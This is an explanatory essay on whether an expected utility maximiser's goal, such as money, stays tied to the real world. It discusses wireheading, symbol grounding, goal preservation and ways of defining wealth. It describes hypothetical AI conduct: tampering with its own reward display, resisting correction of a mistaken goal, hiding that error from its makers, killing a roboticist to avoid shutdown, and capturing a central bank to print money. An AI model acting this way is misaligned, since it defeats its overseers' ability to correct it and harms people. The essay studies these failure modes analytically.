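# Well-grounded expected utility maximisers: whether an AI's goal, such as money, can be tied reliably to the real world

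## What it means for an AI's goal to be about the real world

An expected utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The agent's utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists and philosophers developed the idea as a theory of rational choice for people. AI researchers later borrowed it as a model of what a very capable machine would do, and a good deal of writing about whether such machines would be safe depends on it.

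Much of that writing assumes that the machine's goal is about something, such as paperclips, happy people or money. But a computer contains only numerals and labels that its programmers think of as standing for money. A utility function's utility concept is the thing its designers want it to count. That concept is well-grounded if it keeps referring to the intended thing, even in situations the designers did not foresee. There is a strong argument that a maximiser with a well-grounded concept of money would go on pursuing money in a future that looked nothing like the present. People who accept that argument still disagree about whether anyone could build such a machine.

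### How the agent chooses

The theory distinguishes acts, states and outcomes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates with an umbrella. The acts are taking it and leaving it at home. The states are rain and no rain, and neither state rules out either act. An outcome is what an act leads to in a given state: someone who takes the umbrella ends up dry but encumbered whatever the weather, while someone who leaves it ends up wet in the rain and otherwise dry with free hands. Since the agent does not know which state it is in, it weighs the outcomes by how likely they are:

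EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action and o is one of its possible outcomes. P(o | a) is the probability the agent gives to that outcome if it takes that action. This probability comes from the agent's world model, which is its internal description of how the world is and how it changes. U(o) is the utility of the outcome, and Σ means multiplying the probability by the utility for every possible outcome and adding up the results. Suppose that being dry with free hands is worth 10, being dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 8, and being wet is worth 0. With a 30 per cent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it has an expected utility of 8, so the agent takes it. If the chance of rain falls to 10 per cent, the expected utility of leaving it rises to 9, so the agent leaves it.

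The last step is to compare the totals and take the action with the largest total. Mathematicians write this as "arg max", which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes as an operation that takes a function from actions to scores and returns the action with the highest score.

Suppose an AI's utility is the number of dollars it holds. It has $1,000 and two options. It can make a safe loan that will leave it with $1,100, or a speculative trade that will leave it with either $2,400 or $100, each with probability one half. The loan has an expected utility of 1,100 and the trade has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2,400 + 0.5 × 100 = 1,250, so the AI chooses the trade.

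Many people would make the loan, and that need not be irrational. Each extra dollar can add less utility than the one before. The essay *Weird Things About Money* gives the logarithm as the natural example. An agent with logarithmic utility would value this trade no more highly than a certain $490, so it would make the loan and still be an expected utility maximiser. The shape of the utility curve determines the agent's attitude to risk, but it doesn't determine what the agent is counting. The AI in the running example has the simplest curve, a straight line, so every dollar adds the same amount of utility.

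An AI whose only goal is money has no use for what money buys, so it spends a dollar only if that brings in more than a dollar. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the risk of such a narrow goal with an agent that wants to save the world and creates a sub-agent whose only aim is to make money. The sub-agent might propose plans that look like ordinary money-making but would destroy the world for a larger sum.

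### From the symbol to the dollar

The utility function takes in the world model's description of an outcome, not the outcome itself, and returns a number. In the running example, it might be a short piece of code that looks up an entry named "dollars_held" and returns its value. If the programmers renamed that entry "x17" throughout, the program would behave exactly as before, so something other than the name has to connect the entry to dollars.

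A third option shows why the connection between the AI's goal and the real world matters. Suppose the AI can also break into the software that displays its bank balance and make the screen read $1,000,000, while its real holdings stay at $1,000.

| Action | Expected balance on the display | Expected dollars held |
|---|---|---|
| Make the loan | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Make the trade | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Overwrite the display | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

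An agent whose entry in fact tracks the display will overwrite the display, while an agent whose entry tracks dollars will make the trade. Both agents use the same formula, and both may have the same label on the same line of code. As long as the loan and the trade are the only options, they also act alike, so an observer could not tell them apart by their behaviour.

Overwriting the display is a case of wireheading, which means raising one's own reward or success signal directly instead of achieving what it was meant to track. Tyler's *The Wirehead Problem* compares machines that do this to drug addicts, who stimulate their pleasure centres in place of eating and other rewarding activities. Some designs make wireheading almost inevitable. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) describes a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau in which a reinforcement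 learning agent, one that learns to maximise a reward signal, has access to a "delusion box" that can raise the reward it observes. Ring and Orseau showed that such an agent will choose to use the box. Its only goal is to maximise the signal, so using the box is consistent with that goal. The harder question is about an agent whose designers wanted its utility to depend on the world.

The formula obscures part of the difficulty by treating the agent as separate from the environment it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through a screen and acts on only through a controller, so he can treat his own mind as separate from the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it. A real money-making AI is in Emmy's position. The bank's ledger, the display and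 the memory chip that stores the AI's own "dollars_held" entry are all objects in its world, and in principle it could alter any of them.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists had a version of this puzzle before anyone applied it to machine goals. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything to the computer itself, and not just to the people who read its output. He had in mind systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, based only on the symbols' shapes. He compared this to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more symbols the learner does not understand, without ever connecting a word to a real horse or tree. The usual reply at the time was that symbols get their meaning once someone connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad thought this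 badly underestimated the difficulty. In his view, picking out the objects that symbols refer to is nearly the whole problem of cognition, and if every dictionary entry were already connected to the world, the definitions would hardly matter.

Harnad hoped to give machines meaningful symbols by combining symbolic AI with neural networks. He proposed tying the elementary symbols to learned detectors, which pick out the features that separate, say, horses from everything a system might confuse with a horse. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), readers often take his problem as an elaboration of John Searle's Chinese Room, the 1980 thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. But Harnad's criticism covers only symbolic AI, while Searle's also covers neural networks.

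A goal about money asks for less than Harnad did in one respect and for more in another. It asks for less because the AI need not understand dollars in any rich sense. It is enough that the entry feeding its utility function goes up and down with its dollars and that its predictions about the entry do the same. Harnad himself described the link between his detectors and their objects as purely causal, and he did not credit the detectors with meaning. (What kind of link would count as reference is a question with a large literature of its own.)

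An AI's goal is well-grounded only if its link to the real world also holds in cases nobody has tried. In *Magical Categories*, a blog post of August 2008, Yudkowsky retells a story about a neural network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. The researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then correctly classified all 100 photographs they had held back. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky allows that this may never have happened, and commenters who looked for an original source did not find a solid one. Even if the story is untrue, it illustrates that when two concepts agree on every training example, the data cannot settle which one the system has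 learned. An AI that has only ever worked where the display, the ledger and the spendable money all agree is in the same situation, so its concept of money may work well for years without being well-grounded.

### The conditional claim and its condition

Two claims are easy to confuse. The conditional claim is that if a maximiser's utility concept is well-grounded, the agent will pursue what that concept refers to, even in future situations unlike any its designers built or trained it for. The grounding claim is that people can meet that condition by giving a machine a concept of money, or of anything else, that will keep referring to the right thing.

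The argument for the conditional claim starts from the fact that the agent judges every option by its current utility function. If that function counts dollars, overwriting the display to show a million scores only 1,000, because the number on the screen adds nothing, while the trade scores 1,250. Tomasik (2014) similarly suggests that some agents may avoid wireheading because they are smart enough to see that it would leave their current goals less satisfied. He calls the argument speculative and says that experience with real systems may prove it wrong.

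That reasoning doesn't support the grounding claim. Someone can accept that a machine that really valued dollars would never settle for a fake balance, and still think no one knows how to make a machine value dollars rather than balances. On that view, the machine would be just as persistent, but it would pursue balances instead of dollars.

Because of this separation, defenders of the conditional claim can always answer that an AI that overwrote its display never had a well-grounded concept, so the case does not count against them. If they give that answer every time, the claim becomes true by definition. It keeps some content only because it also requires two things that grounding alone does not supply, and evidence could bear on both. The agent must keep its utility function and go on choosing by it, and its world model must be good enough to recognise opportunities and fakes in an unfamiliar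 setting.

The argument over a wealth-maximising AI goes back at least to the comments under *Magical Categories*. One commenter, evidently Tyler, wrote that "a utility function measured in dollars seems fairly unambiguous". Others replied with ways a machine could satisfy such a function without getting rich in any sense its makers would recognise. Nobody in the exchange used the term "well-grounded expected utility maximiser", but commenters made two claims about the idea. Tyler held that a capable machine would refuse counterfeit utility, a state that looks like success on a goal but isn't. An opponent agreed, but only in the sense that the machine would refuse whatever its existing utility function judged counterfeit, which would not help if its makers had written down the wrong function.

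Most later positions are variations on that disagreement. Optimists such as Tyler accept both claims, at least for wealth, because they think wealth is easy to measure and hard to fake. Yudkowsky's arguments only partly support those who defend the conditional claim. He thinks training examples cannot fully convey the boundaries of the categories people care about, and says this problem can be solved in principle but not by patching. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, replied in the same comments that a sufficiently intelligent machine with wide experience would form good concepts by itself, and that its builders could then find those concepts inside it and make them its goals. A more radical group argues that a utility function is only a mathematical operation on descriptions, so it cannot refer to anything outside the machine. This group expects any powerful maximiser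 to end up tampering with its own inputs. Others worry that learning could undermine a goal that starts out sound. Demski and Garrabrant list among their open problems the "ontological crisis", in which an agent discovers that its goal was defined in terms of things its improved picture of the world no longer contains.

Some people doubt that the question will arise in this form, because they don't expect advanced AI to maximise expected utility at all. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales examines a simple argument that it would at least behave as if it did. Such arguments usually rely on the "money pump", a series of trades that leaves an agent with less money if its preferences break the rules of expected utility theory. EJT, writing during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, objects that money-pump arguments are not theorems and that at least one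 assumption they need is probably false.

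## The argument that a grounded goal survives in unfamiliar futures

Suppose these doubters are wrong, and someone builds an AI that maximises expected utility, with a utility function that counts dollars. The AI learns in the markets of its day, and years later it is running in an economy its makers never imagined. The argument that it would still pursue dollars there derives two consequences from three assumptions about the agent.

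1. The agent has a world model that predicts what each available action would lead to, including actions that affect the agent itself.
2. It scores those predicted outcomes with the utility function it has now, and that function counts dollars.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected score, whatever kind of action that is.
4. So in any situation, familiar or not, it takes the action that it predicts will bring the most dollars, even if nobody has ever made money that way before.
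5. Replacing its utility function is one of the actions it could take. An agent that had stopped counting dollars would usually end up with fewer of them, so this action scores badly and the agent avoids it. It therefore goes on pursuing dollars in later situations too.

The expected utility formula makes the reasoning easier to check. Whatever the agent learns about a strange new economy changes P, its estimate of what its actions would lead to. It does not change the utility function, U. Now let m be the action of replacing U with a different function, U′. The agent scores m as it scores everything else:

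EU(m) = Σₒ P(o | m) × U(o)

The new function, U′, affects this total only through P, because an agent with a different goal would behave differently and so bring about different outcomes. The total doesn't depend on how highly U′ would rate those outcomes. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy quotes the researcher Daniel Dewey making the same point, that the agent chooses by its current function and not by one it may have in the future.

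### Three options, scored in dollars

Suppose the agent has no money today and its utility is the number of dollars it will hold in ten years. It has three options. It can make a trade that has a 60 per cent chance of bringing in $2 million and otherwise brings in nothing. It can alter its balance display to show $1 billion. Or it can rewrite its own goal to count pebbles, which are plentiful.

| Option | Dollars really held (expected) | Number on the display (expected) | Pebbles collected |
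|---|---|---|---|
| Make the trade | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 0 |
| Alter the display | 0 | 1 billion | 0 |
| Rewrite the goal | about 0 | about 0 | 500 million |

Each option scores higher in one column, but the agent's utility function depends only on the dollars column, so the agent makes the trade. The rewrite scores "about" 0 because a pebble-counting agent might well earn some money to hire lorries, but it would spend that money on pebbles. After the rewrite, the agent would be very successful by its new standard, but it doesn't yet use that standard when it makes the decision.

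An agent scores altering the display at zero only if it scores the future itself, not what it will see of that future. *The Domain of Your Utility Function* defends the possibility of scoring the future itself. An agent calculates inside its own mind, but the calculation can use any property of the futures it predicts, such as how many people there are or how many of them have ice cream cones. The paper adds that such preferences still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for representing preferences by expected utility. Some critics deny that a machine can score anything beyond its own inputs, and if they are right, the agent will prefer to alter the display.

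Suppose the agent now faces an economy it has never seen. The exchange where it learned to trade has closed. Machines do nearly all the buying and selling, and they pay one another in credits for computing time. Dollars are available only at a weekly auction, where a few old institutions sell them for credits. The agent studies this market until it can make predictions about it, then compares its options. Sending orders to the closed exchange would bring in nothing, and hoarding credits would bring in no dollars. It estimates that renting out its spare processors and spending the credits at the auction has a 70 per cent chance of yielding $500,000, an expected value of $350,000. It therefore goes into the rental business, which never appeared in its training.

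Two other kinds of machine might have made the same trades as it did on the old exchange. One repeats the patterns of orders that used to earn money, and it would keep sending them after the exchange had stopped responding. The other learned to follow a cue, a rising figure in an account window. The credit accounts have such windows too, so it would accumulate credits and ignore the auction. Neither machine chooses actions by how many dollars they would bring, so neither has any reason to change its behaviour.

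Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot that runs on habit, which he calls "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The robot rolls forward, scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser wherever the image is blue enough. An observer would say that it exists to destroy blue objects. Alexander then puts it in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. On every visit, the robot ignores the projector and fires uselessly through the hologram. If someone fits its camera with a colour-inverting lens, it doesn't resist, and from then on it shoots at yellow objects. Alexander also imagines adding a side module with human-level intelligence. The module understands holograms and lenses, and may be horrified at what the robot is doing, but the robot's code takes no input from it.

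An agent that really minimised the number of blue objects would behave differently in both cases. It would predict that shooting at the hologram leaves just as much blue in the world, so it would destroy the projector instead. It would also predict that a robot with an inverted camera will miss blue objects, so it would keep the lens off or learn to correct for it. The maximiser behaves differently because its predictions determine what it does. Knowledge alone doesn't explain the difference, since the side module has all the knowledge it needs.

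### Why the agent would guard its goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would try to preserve its utility function. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. His example is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist altered its utility function so that it liked burning them, the agent would stop collecting books and start destroying them. Omohundro thought that such a change could be much worse for the agent than death. He expected AIs to harden their hardware, keep copies of their utility functions in several places, and use error correction against accidents and encryption or hashing against tampering. He also expected them to take particular care when upgrading themselves, because they are most vulnerable to unwanted changes while deliberately changing their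 own code.

Omohundro also discussed counterfeit utility, using the example of a chess machine whose utility is the total number of games it will win and which keeps a count of its wins in memory. The machine could simply increase the counter. But its model of the world includes itself, and in that model it wins fewer games if it spends its time adding to the counter. So it would refuse to do this, and would work hard to prevent similar tampering. Omohundro added that this requires the machine's internal model to correctly represent "games of chess" and "winning".

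Omohundro then described a machine for which the condition fails. If evolution had produced the chess machine, and the machine had no access to its own insides while it evolved, its utility function might have settled on "maximise this counter", with the counter wired to a sensor that detects wins. As long as the machine could not reach the counter, it could raise it only by winning at chess. Once it gained access, it would correctly conclude that it could do far better by ignoring chess and changing the counter directly. He used this to explain why people are vulnerable to drugs, because pleasure is a signal of what they want and they can trigger the signal directly.

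So Omohundro's argument supports the conditional claim but leaves the grounding claim open. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that designers don't have the problem if they state the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. That is sound advice about what to aim for, but it doesn't explain how to write such a goal down.

Money was one of his own examples of a measure that people corrupt. In a market society, he wrote, money plays the role of utility, which creates pressure to forge it. Societies respond with tokens that are hard to copy, such as precious coins, intricately printed notes and cryptographically secured bits, and forgers improve their methods in turn. A dollar-maximising AI would not count its own forged notes as wealth, because its utility function gives them no value. It might still print them to deceive others, if it expected to swap them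 for real dollars without getting caught.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the shortest version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* and called it "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Bostrom restricted this to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Subgoals should change all the time as the agent learns. When the money-making AI gives up trading for the rental business, it changes a subgoal to serve the same final goal.

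Bostrom thought goal-content integrity was in a sense more fundamental than survival. A software agent can copy itself or move to another machine, so it need not care whether any one copy or machine survives. If the dollar-counting AI expected a copy of itself to earn just as much, letting someone delete the original wouldn't reduce the dollars it expected. But if it let someone install the pebble goal in every copy, it would expect to lose nearly all of those dollars, because no copy would still be trying to earn them.

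### Where the steps can fail

The argument assumes an agent whose model includes banks, markets and its own hardware, so that it can make predictions about them. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a project at Utrecht University, objects to Omohundro that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space on which it was defined. This is a good objection for an ordinary chess program, which searches through board positions. No position contains a power switch or a win counter, so the program can't form a plan about either. The objection has less force against an agent with the broader model that the argument assumes.

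Even a broad world model can be wrong. In the comments under Alexander's essay, Wei Dai imagined a robot that does choose by predicted consequences, but whose world model is a flat grid of cells, each with its own intrinsic colour. It always predicts that a blue cell will turn some other colour when it fires. This robot would behave just like Alexander's, including with the hologram, because its model has no way to represent a failed shot. A money-making AI could likewise pursue its goal faithfully and fail. In the new economy, it might hand its savings to a swindler because its model overrated his promises. The argument supports the prediction that the agent will keep trying to make money, but not that it will succeed.

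An agent can also lose its goal by predicting wrongly. Yampolskiy makes this objection using Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi, who refuses a pill because he knows it would make him want to kill people. Yampolskiy replies that in real life, an agent that finds a pill does not know what the pill does. Even a machine that judged changes to its goal with 99 per cent accuracy would go astray as soon as someone switched it on, he argues, because it would make trillions of decisions a second.

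That last step overstates the danger. Few of those decisions would concern the agent's own goal, and an agent that knew its error rate could leave its utility function alone. But refusing every upgrade may be expensive, and a maximiser would take that expense into account. Suppose the agent expects to end up with $10 million and is offered an upgrade that would raise this by 5 per cent but has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting its goal and leaving it with nothing. Accepting has an expected value of 0.99 × $10.5 million = $10.395 million, so the agent accepts. It would keep accepting further offers on the same terms, and after 69 upgrades the chance that its goal was still intact would be about one half. The agent would have made no mistake by its own standard. (If it valued dollars logarithmically, it would refuse every offer, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches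 zero.) How well the agent protects its goal therefore depends on what it could gain by putting the goal at risk.

An agent can sometimes make more money by changing its goal. Suppose that a business partner will offer a contract worth $3 million, but only to an agent that can prove it would keep its word even at a loss. An agent that cares only about dollars can't prove this, since it would break its word whenever that paid. If it adopts promise-keeping as a final goal and expects this to cost it $500,000 over the years, it still expects to gain $2.5 million, so it has a financial reason to stop caring only about dollars. Bostrom lists such signalling among the situations in which an agent might change its final goals. He also mentions agents whose goals concern their own goals, other parties who care what the agent's goals are, and utility functions so large that storing part of them takes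 more resources than it is worth. Omohundro gives a similar example, suggested to him by Carl Shulman, in which an agent adds a taste for revenge to its utility function and shows this to its enemies to deter them.

Omohundro thought two of his exceptions were unlikely in practice: a function that rewards its own replacement, and a function too large to store without using a lot of resources. He did not dismiss deterrence in the same way, and the promise-keeping case looks quite ordinary for an agent that relies on making deals. But this case weakens the argument only a little. An agent that has added promise-keeping to its goal still wants dollars, and it made the change only because the change scored well under its old function.

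Yampolskiy suggests, more radically, that an agent that fully understood its own design might realise that its overall "meta-goal" is to fulfil goals in general, whatever its utility function specifies. It could then swap its hard goal for an easy one. But the formula contains no such meta-goal. The dollar-counting agent would value fulfilling a pebble goal only for the dollars this brought in, which would be almost none. A designer could build an agent that valued goal fulfilment itself, and it might well choose pebbles, but its utility function would never have counted dollars.

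Real systems have abandoned their goals, but Eurisko, the example that comes up most in this literature, did not choose in the way the argument assumes. Douglas Lenat developed the program in the late 1970s, and it could modify its own heuristics and goals to make discoveries. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's account of leaving it to run overnight and finding it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries, which let it score well by doing nothing. Omohundro describes another failure in the same program, in which a rule earned a very high rating just by adding its own name to the list of rules behind each success. If Eurisko had judged each change by how many discoveries it would make afterward, it would have rejected both. Lenat's solution was to put the scoring code where Eurisko could not modify it. The failures don't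 refute the argument, but they show that a program can revise its goals without first checking the revision against the old ones.

*AI prediction case study 5* tests Omohundro's drives against human behaviour. If an AI could have any motivation that a human can have, then the drives ought to show up in humans, and they mostly don't. People are not expected utility maximisers and don't often try to become more rational. The closest case is probably the financial trader, who tries to approximate a maximiser of expected money, but only at work. Bostrom adds that people often let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Some change them on purpose, as when someone decides to have a child, expecting to come to value that child in a way they do not yet. These cases are evidence against the idea that nearly every intelligent agent guards its goals. They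 are much weaker evidence against the conditional claim about expected utility maximisers, because even the trader doesn't maximise expected money outside work. Whether advanced AI systems will have fixed goals at all is a separate dispute.

### A wrong goal would last just as long

The argument's conclusion is that the agent will usually go on pursuing whatever U refers to. The same reasoning would hold if U referred to something the designers never intended. Dollars appear in the five steps only because the second step assumes that U refers to them.

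The agent that actually counts the number on the display can score a billion by altering the display. Suppose its makers notice their mistake and prepare a correction that would make it count real dollars. Once corrected, it would make the trade, and the display would read an expected 1.2 million. Its current function scores that outcome 998.8 million lower, so it has a strong reason to prevent the correction. The reasoning that protects a good goal from the arsonist also protects a bad goal from the people trying to fix it. One commenter on Wei Dai's robot noticed this, writing that it might be possible to convert the robot's function over coloured cells into a function over the real world, but "the robot won't agree to any such upgrade".

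More intelligence would not solve the problem. A very capable agent would probably work out what its makers had meant, just as the module in Alexander's robot could work out that the robot was shooting at the wrong things. But unless the agent's utility function gives some weight to what its makers meant, learning this would change its world model and its predictions, but not its goal. The knowledge might even help the agent hide the error until its makers could no longer correct it.

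*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published by Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, gives an example of how far such resistance could go. A chess robot can't win games while it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, and nothing in its utility function counts against murder. The example assumes that the robot has a broad enough model of the world to form such a plan and enough power to carry it out.

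An unfamiliar future can make even an unchanged goal more dangerous. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi, and whose best plan is at first to cooperate with people. If it later expects to calculate more decimals by destroying humanity, its behaviour would turn sinister at once, though its final goal would be the same. Similarly, a dollar-maximiser that had kept to the law for years because fines were expensive would lose that reason to obey it if the courts stopped working. Its makers could predict that it would still want dollars, but they could not infer much from its good record about how it would get them.

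Some researchers have therefore tried to design agents that would accept correction. Yampolskiy describes Stuart Armstrong's proposal of "utility indifference", which adjusts the utility function so that the agent has nothing to gain or lose from a particular event, such as a change to its goal. Yampolskiy thinks the agent could get round this through indirect actions or third parties. Dewey proposed giving the agent a large pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that it updates as it observes the world. Such an agent could benefit from finding out that "dollars" did not mean the number on the display, because this would help it pursue the right goal. But the designers would still have to write the rule for which observations count as evidence for which function, and by the same argument the agent would preserve a mistake in that rule.

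## Why "money" is hard to define for a machine

A maximiser would protect a mistaken goal as carefully as a correct one, so its designers need to define money correctly before they switch it on. Tim Tyler thought this would be fairly easy, but Carl Shulman disagreed. In a few comments under Yudkowsky's 2008 post, their discussion moved from dollars to barrels of oil to access to resources in general.

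### Tyler and Shulman on dollars, oil and gold

Yudkowsky's post criticised a plan for machines that would value human happiness. Tyler thought businesses were far more likely to build early AIs to raise the value of the business, and he pointed to software that picked stocks. He could imagine machines taking over more and more investment decisions until the whole stock market became one huge AI, but he couldn't see how anyone would finance the equivalent for happiness. A sum in dollars also seemed fairly unambiguous to him.

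Shulman first replied with a groan and a link to an encyclopedia article on hyperinflation. Tyler then proposed wealth, meaning access to resources, and suggested converting it into gold, silver or barrels of oil if one didn't trust the local currency. He wrote that wealth, unlike happiness, is "easy to measure, and difficult to counterfeit".

Shulman objected that an AI maximising its US dollars would do far better by taking over the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, than by running any business. If its utility function defined a dollar as something the Federal Reserve issues, the AI could issue itself notes with a face value of 3^^^3 dollars, a number equal to a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. It would keep only as much of the Federal Reserve as the definition required. Making oil the goal instead of dollars would not help, because the AI could found a bank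 that issued far more vouchers, each good for one barrel, than its reserves could cover.

Tyler replied that such vouchers would be worthless in the marketplace and that the AI would realise this as well as anyone. He compared the scheme to wireheading and cited Omohundro's prediction that AIs will try to prevent counterfeit utility.

He was right about an AI that tried to sell its vouchers, but Shulman's AI only has to hold them. The bank will exchange any single voucher for a barrel, so each voucher is worth a barrel when valued on its own. Suppose the bank has a million barrels and the AI holds a trillion vouchers. A function that values each voucher separately and adds up the results returns a trillion barrels, while one that calculates how much oil the AI could actually get returns a million. A designer who wrote "wealth, measured in oil" might have meant either.

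Shulman pointed out that people already value assets in the more generous way. For example, they often value the US government's gold at Fort Knox by multiplying the number of ounces by the market price, but the government couldn't sell it all at that price because the sale would make the price collapse. At $4,000 an ounce, 100 million ounces would be valued at $400 billion. If the price fell steadily during the sale and reached $1,000 by the last ounce, the government would receive an average of $2,500 an ounce, or $250 billion. A slower sale might bring in more, so neither figure is simply the right one. Shulman concluded that a precise definition of wealth would involve huge numbers of value-laden decisions like this one.

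The gap between the two figures is a nuisance for an ordinary investor, but a maximiser that scored itself by price times quantity could widen it on purpose. For example, it could mint a trillion tokens, sell one to an accomplice for $1,000 and value the rest at almost $1 quadrillion.

Shulman also rejected the comparison with wireheading. The AI with the oil bank has acted on the outside world in a way that its utility function rates highly, rather than tampering with a reward counter. An aversion to counterfeit utility wouldn't prevent this, because the AI's current utility function counts its own vouchers as genuine wealth.

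In his last reply, Tyler said he meant actual access to real-world resources, not the value of some register that represents it. He thought a rough measure would do, and that the number of grams of gold the AI could buy would work pretty well. Someone doing it seriously would put together a portfolio of every chemical element, plus space and energy, in proportion to what they expected to need. The exact weights would matter little, because a billionaire who held slightly too much gold would still be very rich.

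That is reasonable for a billionaire who buys a bit of everything, but a maximiser may not do the same. Suppose a gram of gold and 100 kilowatt-hours of energy each score one point, and the AI maximises the total. If it finds that it can produce a point's worth of gold with fewer resources than a point's worth of energy, it will put everything into gold. Its designers could instead count complete baskets, so that gold without energy would score nothing. But Shulman had noted that nobody is making new original Van Goghs, so including such a good could break the function. If every basket had to contain one, the AI could never have more baskets than there were surviving paintings, and if the last painting were destroyed, every plan would score zero. Tyler's choice of elements, space and energy avoids this problem, because none of them is likely to disappear.

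Another commenter objected that an AI measuring wealth in resources would cut down all the trees for lumber and kill all the animals to turn them into oil. To create wealth in the sense people care about, it would have to know what they want, and then its makers could ask for that directly. This is a good argument against building Tyler's machine, but it doesn't show that his goal is poorly defined, since an AI that stripped the forests might be counting what its designers told it to count. Shulman's examples are stronger evidence against Tyler's claim, because in each of them "dollar" and "wealth" don't refer to a single quantity.

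### Five definitions in four futures

The definitions of money a designer might choose mostly agree while the economy works normally, but they disagree in futures where someone has broken or replaced part of the system. The table shows what a capable maximiser would do under each definition.

| What the AI counts | It can hack the display | It has captured the issuer | People have replaced the currency | No human economy remains |
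|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance on the display | Sets the display as high as it will go | Still sets the display | Still sets the display | Keeps the display running |
| Entry in the bank's ledger | Ignores the display | Has the issuer credit its account | Enlarges an account in the old currency | Keeps the ledger running and adds zeros |
| Currency from a named issuer | Ignores the display | Issues itself astronomical sums | Collects old notes that buy nothing | Keeps a shell of the issuer running, if it can |
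| Purchasing power over a basket of goods | Ignores the display | Prints money and spends it before prices catch up | Switches to the new currency | Has no prices to calculate with |
| Control of resources | Ignores the display | Prints money and buys resources before prices catch up | Switches to whatever buys resources | Goes on acquiring matter and energy |

The future with a captured issuer shows how much the choice of definition can matter. Let the AI print 10¹⁵ dollars, which is a quadrillion, and let prices rise a billionfold in response. Dividing the sum by the rise in prices gives its value in old dollars:

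10¹⁵ ÷ 10⁹ = 10⁶

So the quadrillion buys what $1 million used to buy. A business might instead have left the AI with $5 million at the old prices. An AI that counts notes rates printing 200 million times as highly as the business, while one that counts purchasing power rates the business five times as highly as printing.

The second AI might still want to capture the Federal Reserve, because prices take time to rise after new notes are printed. If it could spend a tenth of its new notes, or 10¹⁴ dollars, when prices had risen only a thousandfold, it would get goods worth 10¹⁴ ÷ 10³ = 10¹¹ old dollars, or $100 billion. Counting purchasing power removes the incentive to pile up worthless notes, but not the incentive to print notes and spend them quickly.

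Purchasing power also depends on which prices the function uses. The AI could open a shop that sold one basket of goods for one cent. Dividing its quadrillion dollars by that price gives 10¹⁷ baskets, though the shop has only one. As in the oil-bank and Fort Knox examples, the function applies the price of one item to a quantity that nobody could trade at that price. A better function would calculate how many baskets the AI could actually buy, but it would need a model of every seller's stock and of how each seller would react to a very large order.

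Control of resources is the only definition in the table that gives the AI real work to do in an empty world, but it is also the one least like money. "Control" is also ambiguous. An investor in London can control a mine in Chile without going there, because courts and police will enforce the investor's rights. If control means legal ownership, it would end if the courts disappeared. If it means the physical ability to dig up the ore and use it, an AI that owned half the world's mines but no digging machines would count as poor today. The designers would have to choose between these meanings while the two still mostly coincided.

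### Money as a social institution

Before Shulman joined in, another commenter had raised a different objection to Tyler. The commenter wrote that dollars are tokens in "a vast, partly consensual and partially reified game", and that teaching an AI to understand them as more than data points would be about as hard as teaching it to assess human happiness. In the hyperinflation example, people accept the notes but want many more of them. If people stopped accepting the notes, they might no longer be money.

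Searle (1995) tried to explain how people construct an objective social reality that includes money. His basic formula is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a printed piece of paper (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C) because people there collectively treat it as money. Times Higher Education's *To know for a fact*, a review of Searle's book, compares money with tables. People can use a flat piece of wood, iron or stone as a table, but not running water, because a table needs certain physical properties to work. Money doesn't depend on its physical properties in that way. It works because people have given it a status, and the paper would stop being money if they withdrew that status, even if the paper itself didn't change.

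Money is hard to define for a machine because whether a shop will take a $20 note depends on what a great many people think and do. It is still as much a matter of fact as the note's weight, and an AI could learn to predict it very well.

Most money isn't paper. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange with Searle, Barry Smith objects that when money is in a bank account, there is nothing physical for people to treat as money. The obvious candidate is the electronic record, but a bank can move its records to a new computer without making anyone richer or poorer. The record seems to keep track of the money rather than to be the money. This is a problem for a designer who has told an AI to count the ledger entry. If the bank collapses and its computers keep running, the entry will stay the same even though the customer can no longer spend the money.

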